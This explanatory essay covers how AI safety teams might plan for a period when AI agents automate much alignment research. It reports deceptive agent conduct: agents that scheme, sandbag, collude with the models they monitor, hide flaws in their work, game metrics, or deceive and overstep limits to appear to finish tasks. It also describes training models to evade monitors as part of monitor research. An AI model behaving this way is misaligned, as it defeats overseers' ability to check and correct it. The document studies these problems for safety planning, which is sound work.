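# Organizing Alignment Teams for a Surge of AI Research Labor

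## What crunch time is and what a playbook for it contains

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, and to find out whether they do. Few people do this work. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* estimates that about 600 researchers worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025, a small part of all AI research. The leading AI companies expect AI systems to supply much of the missing labor, possibly during a short, hurried period known in the field as crunch time. In that period, AI can do much of the work of AI research, but nobody yet knows whether the systems it helps build are safe. A playbook for crunch time is a written plan of roles, routines and decision rules for a safety team to use under this pressure.

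### The plan that makes a playbook necessary

The companies plan to use each generation of AI to help align the next. A company starts with a research agent (Agent N), an AI system that carries out research tasks over many steps with little human input. People test it with methods they understand and, if they judge it safe enough to use under supervision, have it work on its successor, Agent N+1. Agent N writes and runs experiments, searches Agent N+1 for bad behavior, and helps develop training to correct it. Once the people in charge are satisfied with the evidence, Agent N+1 does the same work on Agent N+2. People delegate larger pieces of the work at each step because the agents get better at it and there is more of it to do. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in October 2025 that she was fairly optimistic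 about having each generation manage the risks of the next.

In 2022, while working on alignment at OpenAI, Jan Leike proposed that researchers aim for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system aligned and skilled enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. It would not have to outdo the best human experts, since it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. Leike acknowledged the drawback that such a system would probably also speed up ordinary machine-learning research, which much of empirical alignment research resembles.

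OpenAI turned the idea into a program in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it at great scale. They gave themselves four years, and the company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team collapsed in 2024, well before its deadline, and Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. OpenAI still wants to automate alignment research, but as one use of a general AI researcher. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, the company claimed to have an automated "research intern" and aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

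Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, argued for the MVP route in a 2025 essay. He compared it with a "humans-only path", on which people work out by themselves how to build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. An alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so people who could succeed on the humans-only path could also succeed on the MVP path. People might also be able to build the MVP but need its help to do the rest. The argument is that the MVP route is at least as feasible as the humans-only path, and it leaves open whether either is feasible.

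Carlsmith thinks the MVP route could fail in several ways. People may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, and so unable to train agents to do it or to trust the result. The agents may scheme, sabotaging the work or holding back their ability in pursuit of power. There may also be practical failures, with too little data on what good alignment research looks like, too little of the dull engineering that makes an agent useful for a particular job, or too little time, computing power or staff once the agents are ready. He admitted he had no "fancy responses" to these practical failures; someone has to put in the work and make the time. They are also the failures a safety team can do most about by organizing itself well, and a playbook is mainly a remedy for them.

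People can delegate more research to AI agents and still stay involved. Carlsmith reserves the word "hand-off" for the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe or good. Short of that point, agents could continue their research while people read the results as they arrive and step in when they find a problem.

Other researchers doubt that the chain will work even with people in it. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that good behavior in chatbot roles is very little evidence about more independent and far more capable systems. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrusted AI safely, pointed to training that rewards models for keeping quiet about flaws in their own work. An agent with that habit could pass it to its successor. If each handover had a 95% chance of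 going well, independently of the others, five in a row would all go well about 77% of the time. Inherited faults would make the handovers dependent and the odds worse, because an agent that shares its predecessor's blind spots is a poor judge of them. Leike himself acknowledged in January 2026 that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", since their models were not yet superhuman.

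### What counts as crunch time

People who use the term disagree about when the period begins and how long it lasts. In 2021, Eli Tyre asked on the forum LessWrong how to prepare for "final crunch time". He started from a claim he had heard in the field, that most of the useful alignment work would happen in the last few years or months before transformative AI, when researchers could study systems close to the dangerous ones. Because this definition depends on when transformative AI arrives, nobody can be sure they are in crunch time until it is nearly over.

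Cotra's version of crunch time opens when AI automates AI research, which people can at least look for, and closes when uncontrollably powerful superintelligence arrives. Wiblin, introducing the interview, put its length at "perhaps a year or less". In the conversation Cotra was less definite and spoke of a 12-month, a two-year or a six-year window. In six years a team could hire, train people and rebuild its methods after a false start, but in one year it would mostly have to use what it already had.

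A narrower definition circulated on the alignment forums in 2025. It starts "early crunch time" when a company has trained its first model able to cause a catastrophe if deployed carelessly, and ends it when the company starts using that model internally. On this view, about 90% of the real safety work happens in this period, researchers' hours are extremely scarce, and each day of delay might cost the company a billion dollars in revenue. It would then make sense to spend months beforehand to save days, or even hours, later. These numbers are guesses, offered to invite criticism. The definition has a practical advantage over broader definitions because it ties the period to two decisions that a company makes and can record.

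That merit depends on companies continuing to train a model, test it and then release it to their staff, and one reply to the 2025 definition was that they may not. If progress is gradual, a company might add and swap parts in a system of several models and tools, with many configurations in use at once. The system might then become dangerous without anyone noticing until well afterwards. Cotra's window has a similar weakness, since research can also be automated piece by piece. The term can still be useful, but a playbook that takes effect on a declared first day of crunch time may never take effect.

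### Research automation in late 2026

The newest figures date from November 2026. That month's installment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks with the company's internal data and staff, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities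 on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though staff said that research still advanced mainly with AI as an assistant. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

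It is unclear whether crunch time has begun. People with unusually deep access were still arguing about whether Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold that it had set in advance in its own safety policy. After METR's assessment, Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In 2025 she had expected AI to surpass top human experts at all remote computer work only in the early 2030s. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to METR that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised a report on where the company stood against the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

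The usual measure of an agent's ability is its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human would need. By this measure, OpenAI's October figures suggest a horizon of two or three hours for the work its researchers actually delegate. A 50% horizon also means that the agent fails half of the tasks of that length, so a team planning around such figures has to allow time for finding out which ones failed.

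Uplift is how many times faster a person or team works with AI than with some comparison, such as last year's tools. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift from the newest model to be as high as 12 times. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into them and partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized a survey behind one of Anthropic's risk reports, citing its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

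Arithmetic may explain some of the gap between 12 and 2. If AI speeds up part of the work *k* times and leaves a share *s* untouched, the whole goes faster by a factor of 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*). With half of the work untouched and the other half 12 times faster, the overall speedup is about 1.85. Even with infinitely fast agents, it could not exceed 2. Readers of an essay on Anthropic's uplift by Kwa, a METR researcher writing in his own name, worked through this limit for code. For a safety team, the untouched share includes waiting for training runs, reading results and deciding what to try next, which adding agents does little to speed up.

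The kind of task matters as much as its length. People can check success on a crisp task against clear criteria, such as a score on a fixed test or a proof that a computer can verify. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well. For example, deciding whether a training method lowers the rate of a known bad behavior is a fairly crisp task, but deciding whether that behavior is the one to worry about is fuzzy. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods from "conceptual" research, which humans evaluate mainly by thinking about it. Anthropic has given its automated alignment researchers only crisp tasks, using benchmarks to decide whether a fix works.

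METR's doubling, too, comes from an index of tasks that are easy to verify, and METR warned that it might overstate the real improvement. If agents speed up easily verified work first, much of the gain will go to making models more capable, because capability research has many clear measures of progress. Carlsmith takes some comfort that trouble in evaluating results slows capability research as well, and he hopes that agents doing vast amounts of checkable alignment research will improve the methods for judging the rest. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, is less hopeful about the near term. He thinks the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and choosing which questions matter, and in March 2026 he thought this unlikely to change within 18 months. Both could be right, since Carlsmith's hope has no date attached, but a team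 with only a year would have to plan on Africa's assumption.

### What goes into a playbook

A playbook has five parts, and a gap in one tends to undermine the others. Preparation covers what the team builds, writes down and practices before the agents arrive. Roles cover which decisions and kinds of research people keep, and who answers for what the agents produce. Assignment covers how the team divides a research problem into pieces that agents can take on, and how it handles fuzzy pieces differently from crisp ones. Review covers who or what checks the agents' work, and how much evidence the team needs before it relies on a result or trusts the next system. Redirection covers the rules for moving people, agents and computing power when conditions change. Where possible, the team ties these rules to triggers, which are observations it has specified in advance.

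The parts of a playbook depend on one another, as OpenAI's figures illustrate. Infobae reported that by October 2026 each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labor per calendar day. Checking each of those agent-days for an hour and 25 minutes would fill a researcher's eight-hour day. A team that multiplied its agents without changing its review process would have to choose, during crunch time, between leaving most of the work unread and doing nothing but review.

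The safety frameworks that AI companies publish serve a different purpose from a playbook. In a framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a company tells governments, customers and the public which AI abilities it regards as dangerous and what safeguards or reports it will owe when a model reaches them. Cotra's remark about "dramatic acceleration" concerns one of these thresholds. Even if she is right and Anthropic has crossed it, its alignment researchers would still need to know which projects to drop right away, how many agents to move and who has the authority to move them. The framework sets the company's obligations, which a team can meet well or badly. A playbook can also stay private and change every week, which would be strange for a public commitment.

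Published plans are least detailed where a playbook would have to be most specific. Wiblin noted in 2025 that no company had committed to redirecting a specific fraction of its AI labor to safety during crunch time. OpenAI's 2023 promise did include a number, but it was for computing power. *Putting up Bumpers*, by an Anthropic researcher, proposes making it a top priority for early human-level systems to build safeguards that would let developers notice a misaligned model and correct course. This is useful for the review part of a playbook and some of the redirection part. Carlsmith's essay is relevant to assignment and review, and the forum writing mostly to preparation. No complete playbook had turned up in public by late November 2026, though companies may well have fuller private plans.

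## METR's rehearsal with imagined future agents

In early 2026, three METR researchers rehearsed a working day with much stronger agents. They spent two hours pretending that their agents could do tasks that take a skilled person 200 hours. Kwa (2026), who designed and ran the exercise, described it in *We spent 2 hours working in the future*, which METR published that March. He thought that by late 2027 new models might arrive so fast that METR could not keep up without AI help, and he did not want the staff to start learning how to use that help when they were already behind.

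### How the game worked

One manager and two researchers played themselves, with the priorities they had at the time. Kwa acted as game master and decided what the imagined agents could do. He had tried the game twice before with a single player.

In the game, only METR had the strong agents. Everyone else had the technology of February 2026, when the best agents had a time horizon of about 12 hours. So the players were still evaluating 2026 models and had to email people who worked at the ordinary pace. Kwa gave the agents the same uneven abilities as real ones, so they were extremely good at work that is easy to check and only decent at messier work. They could write as well as a junior METR employee, given the relevant context. They ran twice as fast as the fast mode of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and METR could afford to run them at that speed.

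The players spent 15 minutes choosing goals, 35 minutes on each of two simulated days, and 35 minutes on a debrief. Each day had two half-day turns. A turn began with a five-minute meeting, and then the players had ten minutes to fill in a shared spreadsheet, hour by hour, with what they and their agents were doing. The afternoon turn also covered the agents' overnight work.

### Deciding whether an agent had succeeded

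Kwa's rule for clean tasks was that the agents would succeed half the time on a task that takes a person 200 hours and 80% of the time on one that takes 40 hours. A task was "clean" if it was about as easy to specify and check as the average task in HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons. Kwa estimated the human time for each action in his head, using METR's knowledge of how long certain jobs had taken its staff. He thought of a 200-hour task as containing about one big mistake on average, so a failed task could still leave the player with something worth repairing.

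These two success rates also suggest how often the agents would fail at smaller jobs, if the odds of success improve by the same factor each time a task gets five times shorter. The odds are 1 to 1 at 200 hours and 4 to 1 at 40 hours, so they would be 16 to 1 at eight hours, a success rate of about 94%. Each player entered at least 16 actions. If each action would take a person a day, the player should expect about one to fail, and would not know which one in real life.

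In an earlier version of the game, Kwa gave each task a messiness score from 0 to 5, divided the human time by 2^messiness to get an effective length, and rolled for success. As written, the formula makes messy tasks easier, since a 40-hour task with a score of 2 would count as only 10 hours. He presumably meant each point of messiness to double the effective length. The same task would then count as 160 hours, and the agents would succeed about 55% of the time.

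Kwa dropped the formula because it was too cumbersome for three players with so many actions each, and because the score was subjective anyway. Instead, the players quickly guessed whether the agents would succeed and ran the guess by him. For tasks that are hard to check, he chose whatever outcome he judged plausible.

### Three to five times faster

Most participants estimated that the imagined agents made them three to five times faster than they were in February 2026. They thought they had done one to two weeks of work in two days, which is 2.5 to 5 times the normal pace. Kwa did not put much weight on these estimates because participants might have been too optimistic about how much they would get done, and he expected the speedup to vary a lot between teams.

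He did use it to estimate roughly how speedup might grow with the time horizon. A 200-hour horizon is about 17 times as long as a 12-hour one. If speedup is proportional to the horizon raised to some power *a*, and a horizon 17 times as long makes a team three times as fast, then 17^*a* = 3, and *a* = ln 3 / ln 17 = 1.10 / 2.83, or about 0.39. With the players' upper estimate of a fivefold speedup, *a* = ln 5 / ln 17 = 1.61 / 2.83, or about 0.57.

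The difference matters for planning. With an exponent of 0.39, doubling the horizon makes a team about 31% faster, and a tenfold speedup needs a horizon of about 4,400 hours, or more than two years of one person's work. That is roughly 370 times the horizon in February 2026. With 0.57, doubling the horizon makes the team about 48% faster, and a tenfold speedup needs a horizon of about 700 hours. Both curves come from a single guess, because every curve of this form gives a speedup of 1 at the starting horizon. They therefore cannot show whether a power law is the right shape.

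The starting point is uncertain too. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long tasks from 5,305 coding sessions would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings for seven METR staff in January 2026 ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times. These figures cover only the tasks people chose to do with the agent, so multiplying them by the game's estimate would not give a valid total.

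It is also unclear which kind of uplift the players' number measures. METR (2026) distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. In its example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents, which take one hour each, and making code changes, which take five. AI then cuts a code change to one hour. The engineer could now do the old day's work 1.67 times as fast. If the engineer keeps splitting the day evenly, the new day's output would have taken three times as long without AI. The value of the output, which METR sets equal to the square root of the product of documents and code changes, grows 2.24 times. Under simplifying assumptions, including that people divide their time well, uplift in value always lies between the other two.

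A player who reports doing two weeks of work in two days is probably comparing those two days with how long the same output would have taken at the old speed, which is the most flattering of the three measures. This measure can be much higher than the others when agents make low-value work quick to do. Kwa (2026) reported in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that METR's staff already produce a lot of code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. He guessed that some of this code might be worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code.

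People also tend to overestimate their own speed. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times faster with AI, but the median answers to the three questions about the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favored the explanation that its staff knew about its early 2025 trial, in which developers overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent by 40 percentage points on average. The players in the game came from this unusually skeptical group, but they were estimating the effect of agents that nobody had used.

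Even if each researcher worked three times faster, research overall would speed up by less, because it also needs computing power. In the same essay on Anthropic, Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speedup is the labor speedup to the power 0.55 times the growth in computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays fixed, the players' labor speedup of three to five times becomes an overall speedup of about 1.8 to 2.4 times. The exponents are meant for research at AI companies, and a safety team that runs small experiments might do somewhat better.

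### A 42-day project with eight hours of agent work

After the game, Kwa imagined how METR might carry out a whole project with such agents, using the example of a paper on whether AI models that share a scratchpad can sabotage research while a monitor watches them. He estimated that the project would take about 42 days, or 1,000 hours, from first idea to publication. Agents would do only about eight hours of the work, not counting time spent running the evaluations.

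Some of the steps he lists run in parallel, so the longest chain of steps sets the length of the project. That chain adds up to 42 days if the project's provisional approval comes before the parallel work.

| What the project is waiting for | Steps on the longest chain | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Provisional approval (2 days), review by METR's leadership (5), review by the AI company (14), final internal review (3) | 24 days |
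| Experiments and access | Fine-tuning public models while waiting for an unreleased one (10 days), running the evaluation on them (2) | 12 days |
| The researcher | Developing the idea and design (2 days), reading the models' attempts (2), writing the post (2) | 6 days |
| Agents | Building the evaluation (3 hours), first analysis and draft (1), revised analysis (1), final edits (2) | 7 hours |

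Kwa's eight-hour total includes small tasks that agents do along the way. If agents did the seven hours of listed work instantly, the project would finish less than 1% sooner. If they took ten times as long, it would finish about two and a half days later. Halving the AI company's review would save a week, 24 times as much as instant agents would.

Most of the gain from agents has already happened by this point. Kwa thought that building the evaluation would have taken more than two weeks in 2024, but the imagined agents do it in three hours. If it still took two weeks, the project would last about 56 days. Making this step even faster would save almost no time.

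Some of the obvious remedies would not help either. If the company gave METR immediate access to the unreleased model, METR would avoid a ten-day wait, but the project would be no shorter because fine-tuning the public models also takes ten days. Eliminating both delays would save only four days, because human contractors need six days to check a sample of the results. A team has to look for the longest chain again each time it removes a delay.

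Researchers can work three to five times faster even if each project barely gets shorter, because they can run several projects at once. In Kwa's example, the researcher spends six days on the longest chain and up to three more fixing broken tasks while the evaluation runs. Someone who spent about nine days on each project could perhaps carry three or four at a time. Reviewers would then have three or four times as many drafts to read, and the 24 days of review would grow unless they also worked faster. Kwa expected people to take on projects until switching between them slowed them down too much, and then to spend the extra time improving each one.

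Running projects in parallel helps less when each one depends on what the team learned from the last. In one year of crunch time, a team could complete only eight such projects one after another, however many agents it had. If the work consists of testing a fix, finding out why it failed and testing a better one, the number of rounds may matter more than the number of projects.

The 42 days are Kwa's extrapolation. The game covered only two days, so the players never had to wait out a two-week review and could fill their time with work that nobody else was holding up. This is another reason to think that three to five times is too high for a full project.

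### How the players used their time

Kwa noticed that researchers in the game no longer had time to develop an idea for days before trying it, because agents could build a first version in a couple of hours and the researcher could then revise it. Players spent their time understanding the results when a task was well within the agents' ability, and checking the work when it was near the limit.

Kwa estimated that agents could do perhaps 200 hours of human work overnight, but only on suitable tasks, such as improving a well-defined score. Researchers would therefore have to plan their projects so that long tasks of this kind were ready in the evening. How they divide the work also matters. Under the game's rules, a single 200-hour task has a 50% chance of success by morning. Five unrelated 40-hour tasks have an 80% chance each, so the researcher can expect four good results. If the five are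 parts of one product and all have to work, the chance is only about 33%, assuming independent failures. Splitting up a task helps only if someone can check the parts and repair the bad ones separately.

Because agents could build things with little human effort, the set of ideas worth trying also changed. Instead of choosing the best idea, a researcher could have agents build the top three at the same time. Kwa found that this made it harder to stay organized, and he doubted that AI-written dashboards would fully solve the problem. Nate Rush, one of the players, spent the first day directing agents to improve METR's systems for collecting data from people. On the second day he was fully occupied with trying to understand what the other two players' agents had built.

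Tom Cunningham, another player, spent the game writing down what he wanted and commenting on what the agents produced. He might ask for a table of benchmarks for assessing risk, with each claim marked to show whether an independent agent had confirmed it. When he did not like the result, he revised his goals and the agents tried again. Kwa already worked in a similar way, writing design documents for agents to implement, and he expected the practice to spread.

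The players soon ran into delays that agents could not remove, especially waiting for experiments and for comments from other people. Cunningham proposed that each report come with agents' predictions of what METR's leaders would say about it, what a survey or benchmark would find, and how people on Twitter would react. He could then improve the report before taking up anyone's time, and ask for real feedback when it would teach him the most. Kwa similarly proposed starting long experiments before knowing whether the project would need them. This uses extra computing power to save time, so it is practical only if a team has computing power to spare.

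Cunningham compared the work to being the principal investigator of a university laboratory, who reviews other people's results and advises them on what to do next. He said that principal investigators often have no time to follow a detailed statistical argument, so junior researchers have little reason to check it, and the laboratory may publish superficial papers. He worried less about this with agents because it is always easy to have another agent check the work. He also thought that less experienced staff would struggle to contribute, which could be a problem for a team that planned to hire many new people for crunch time.

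He had not settled what agents should remember. If a researcher corrects one graph, an agent has to work out whether the correction applies to that graph, to all graphs or to the whole report. The researcher may also be wrong, perhaps because of a misunderstanding, and the agent needs some way to handle that. When many agents work on one project, they also need to agree on arbitrary choices, such as which software library to use.

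### Criticisms and replies

One reader objected that the game's results depend heavily on letting the game master decide how well agents do on tasks that are hard to check. He had been having Claude Opus run experiments with only high-level feedback. When he looked closely, he often found very poor decisions that he could not have seen from the final results, and by the time he was satisfied with the experiment he had lost much of the time he had saved. He suggested that as such tasks became more complex, checking them could take longer and become a huge bottleneck.

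Kwa had proposed that agents supply "proofs of correctness", such as tests, notes showing where the code implements each line of the design and, in extreme cases, formal verification. The reader was not sure this would be enough. Such evidence can show that code matches the design, but it is much less useful for showing that the design was a good way to answer the question, which is often the hard part of a fuzzy task.

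Another reader did not understand how Kwa had simulated a 200-hour horizon. Kwa explained that he had watched the spreadsheet constantly, asked the players about their actions and compared each one with the time similar work had taken METR's staff. This is a reasonable method for clean tasks. But two months earlier, in a note for METR (2026), he had pointed out that the tasks used to measure time horizons are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. None of the tasks involves exchanges with a person. A 200-hour horizon therefore does not determine how well an agent would work with colleagues who keep changing their minds, so Kwa had to judge that himself.

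Later evidence partly supports his choice of abilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, found that real agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They did significantly worse at challenges requiring strategic judgment. METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish a task or appear to finish it. The game's success rates don't count this behavior separately. An agent that hides its failure may waste more of its user's time than one that fails openly, because the user may also spend time building on the result.

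A third criticism came from a reader who considered the guessed feedback little more than a basic sanity check and doubted that AI would be good at such predictions. Kwa replied that agents were starting to be good at them if they had enough context. He thought an agent with every document that Beth Barnes, METR's head, had ever written, and with her real comments on its earlier guesses, might match at least half of her feedback. He said this would be crucial when she had three times as many projects to review. It would probably save her from repeating familiar comments, but the agent might well miss objections that nobody on the project had thought of, and a correct guess would not give the project her approval.

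Alignment teams have further reasons to be careful with the results. The players used very strong agents to study much weaker models, so they did not have to ask whether the agents could be trusted to study systems like themselves or their successors. They also had all the computing power they needed, and the exercise assumed that nothing else in the world changed. During crunch time, a safety team would probably compete for computing power with colleagues using equally strong agents to build the next model. METR's work on evaluations overlaps with alignment research, but the players mostly did data analysis, reports and infrastructure, which are easier to check than a judgment about which safety problem matters most.

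A two-hour game with three players cannot show how much of this depends on the players. Kwa hoped to run it about once a month with different teams, and the players had enjoyed it, rating it 9, 9 and 11 out of 10. He suggested a version with a 50-hour horizon to help METR plan its next quarter, if real agents did not pass that horizon first, as well as versions with better tools for managing agents and one about AI research and development. METR's *Notes*, which published the first exercise, had no report of a second by mid-November 2026. METR may have repeated it privately, but no public report of a later run, there or at another organization, had turned up by the end of that month.

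## What to prepare before the labor arrives

In METR's game, strong agents appeared on the first morning and the players had 15 minutes to decide what to do with them. A real safety team can start deciding months or years earlier. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (Hobbhahn, 2025) lists what a team could build in that time. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, but he wrote the post in a personal capacity. He called it "fairly quick and dirty" and hoped that people with more expertise would write better, narrower versions.

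Hobbhahn considers it a bad plan to build an AI as good as a top researcher and then ask it to solve alignment. The company would have little reason to trust the AI with that much power. The request is also too vague, and people who hadn't worked out how to judge alignment plans would struggle to tell whether the AI's answer was any good. A team can work on all three problems before the AI exists.

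### Pipelines for the next model

Hobbhahn distinguishes pipeline automation, in which AI carries out a human-designed procedure, from research automation, in which AI takes over growing parts of the research itself, including the ideas. In 2025 he thought models could already run many useful safety pipelines but doubted they were ready for research automation. He expected research agents to progress from well-scoped 30-minute projects to well-scoped four-hour projects, with hit-and-miss ideas of their own, and then to loosely defined projects of eight hours or more. Based on OpenAI's October 2026 figures, its agents are probably near the four-hour stage, though completion rates are poor evidence about the quality of an agent's ideas.

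A good pipeline improves the day a better model comes out, as coding tools such as Cursor do. Hobbhahn guessed that AI companies already had such pipelines for capabilities, such as ones that turn each new large model into a much smaller one that is almost as capable. He wanted similar pipelines for safety.

His worked example is trusted monitoring, in which a model that people have reason to trust watches the actions of another model. The input is a newly trained model. Before it arrives, the team prepares the tests it will need and the procedures that the model will later run. Once the model is there, the team takes these steps:

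1. It checks whether the model is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests. The team might fine-tune the model to see whether hidden abilities appear, or have testers try to draw them out. This comes early because a sandbagging model's other scores mean little.
2. It tests whether the model can serve as a trusted monitor, for instance by checking whether it would collude with the model it is supposed to watch. If it cannot, the team tries to show that a smaller model it already trusts can monitor the new one.
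3. It looks for signs that the model is egregiously misaligned.
4. It puts the model to work, under a trusted monitor, on the prepared procedures. These include attacking other models to find their weaknesses, writing tests of how models tend to behave, building better environments for testing monitors and searching for security holes.

The output is a set of better tests and monitors for the next model. Hobbhahn does not say what the team should do if the model fails the third step, or how much evidence would be enough at any step. A playbook would have to specify both in advance, because a company eager to use its new model will press the team to pass it.

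Monitors also need environments to train in. Hobbhahn thinks the biggest obstacle is a lack of large, varied and realistic ones, and that researchers too often test monitors in narrow settings that favor the defender. Ideally, the task would be complicated but the misbehavior easy to confirm afterwards, for example by checking whether a file contains a certain string, so that a program could grade the monitor's verdicts automatically. The team would train one model to achieve harmless stand-ins for harmful outcomes without getting caught, and train the monitor to catch it. The team would then use the monitor on an ordinary model that was never trained to evade it, which should leave some margin for error.

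Hobbhahn thinks that with the right setup a team could spend $1 million or more on this contest and see the monitor's F1 score rise reliably. The F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), combines precision (*P*), the share of the monitor's alarms that are correct, and recall (*R*), the share of bad runs that it catches. The score depends heavily on how common bad runs are. If half of the test runs are bad, a monitor that catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones has a precision of 99% and an F1 score of 0.94. If one run in 1,000 is bad, which is closer to ordinary use, the same monitor's precision falls to about 8% and its F1 score to 0.15. A team that measured F1 only on the evenly split test could therefore spend $1 million and still have a monitor whose alarms are mostly false in ordinary use.

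Hobbhahn sketches a similar pipeline for evaluations. AI already writes many simple test questions, and the next step would be for it to generate whole simulated environments. Later, agents might work around the clock to improve a million complex scenarios while people decide which threats the scenarios should cover. He expects specialized agents to do this at least one generation before AI can automate AI research in general, because building evaluations is a narrower skill. An agent can test how a more capable model tends to behave, but it will have more trouble writing tests of what that model can do, unless a program can verify the answers.

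Pipelines matter less in areas where progress comes mostly from insight. Hobbhahn's examples are scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check) and the study of model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it). For these areas, he recommends writing down projects for later agents and working out how to judge new methods.

Even where pipelines help, adding a better model is only part of the work. *Building AI Research Fleets* argues that research automation will not produce a plug-and-play "AI scientist". It compares the change to the industrial revolution, which broke the craftsman's job into specialized, repeatable tasks rather than simply replacing him with a machine. Someone has to divide a safety team's work in the same way before a new model can fit into it.

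### Projects, metrics and order of work

When agents can easily run experiments, ideas for experiments become scarce relative to the capacity to run them. Hobbhahn therefore suggests that some researchers spend a meaningful part of their time writing project descriptions instead of running projects. The descriptions would resemble Anthropic's list of safety project ideas for its research fellows, but the first sufficiently capable AI would do the projects.

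A stock of project descriptions could run out quickly. Ten researchers running agents at OpenAI's October 2026 rate would use 57 working days of agent labor every day. If the average project took an agent five days, the team would need about 11 new projects a day, and a stock of 200 would last two and a half weeks. It would last longer if agents could propose sensible follow-ups. Hobbhahn notes that this approach suits research that splits into many parallel projects but may not suit research in which each project depends on the previous one.

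People also have to judge thousands of finished projects, often with little time to understand them. Hobbhahn wants a large set of metrics that track real progress and are hard to game, since he expects some agents to try. He also wants teams to have dedicated people and procedures for working out which adversarial strategy a model might be using.

Metrics can be misleading even when every agent is honest. Suppose agents propose 1,000 training methods, none of which has any effect, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 1,000 will typically score about 3.2 points above average and look like a breakthrough. If the team reruns the leading methods on fresh data, most of the lucky ones will score lower, but a method that exploits a flaw in the metric will score well again.

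A reply to Hobbhahn's post suggested treating metrics like published software. Each metric would have a version number, so that nobody compared scores from before and after a change, and a public log would explain every fix. People and agents would try to break the metric before the team relied on it, and the team would keep part of the test data private. Three to five models from different companies would vote on each result, and human annotators would check 1% to 2% of the results. Spot checks catch common faults much better than rare ones. If an exploit affected 1% of 1,000 results, a 2% sample would have only about an 18% chance of including any affected result.

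Hobbhahn would also start by automating the safety work that other safety work depends on. If a model can recognize a test and behave well only during it, the team should learn to measure or reduce that awareness before relying on alignment tests. Likewise, if the plan is to have a trusted model watch an untrusted one, the team has to run the tests that establish trust before the monitoring starts. An argument that a system is safe usually rests on assumptions that build on one another, so an error in an early one can undo much of the later work.

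Some of the work should also scale with computing power. Hobbhahn asks which safety method could use $1 billion of computing power to produce predictable gains in safety, and proposes a way to look for one. A funder would give a small organization $2.5 million to automate a single safety idea, with $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for experiments and $400,000 for a final test of scaling. In that test, the organization would repeatedly double its spending on the method, ending with a $200,000 run. If results improved predictably, the funder would pay for larger runs. Otherwise the organization would close or try something else.

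A billion dollars is 5,000 times the largest run in that test, or about 12 more doublings, so results at that scale could differ a lot from even a clean trend. Still, a team with such a trend would have a much better case for a share of the company's computing power than a team with only a promising idea. A May 2026 essay on AI and mathematics suggested that almost nobody was building infrastructure that could usefully spend more than $100 million of computing credits on safety-relevant mathematics.

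### Integration delay

Integration delay is the time between an AI gaining an ability and a team using it effectively. *Automating AI Safety* (2025), a list of short projects that grew out of a research mentoring program, quotes an abridged estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that accounts for such delays. Greenblatt imagined, "quite optimistically", one year with AIs that speed up work threefold and another with AIs that speed it up tenfold. He supposed that safety researchers might lose half the benefit to integration delays, the extra effort of working safely, and the difficulty of speeding up safety work in particular. That would leave six additional years' worth of work at the old pace.

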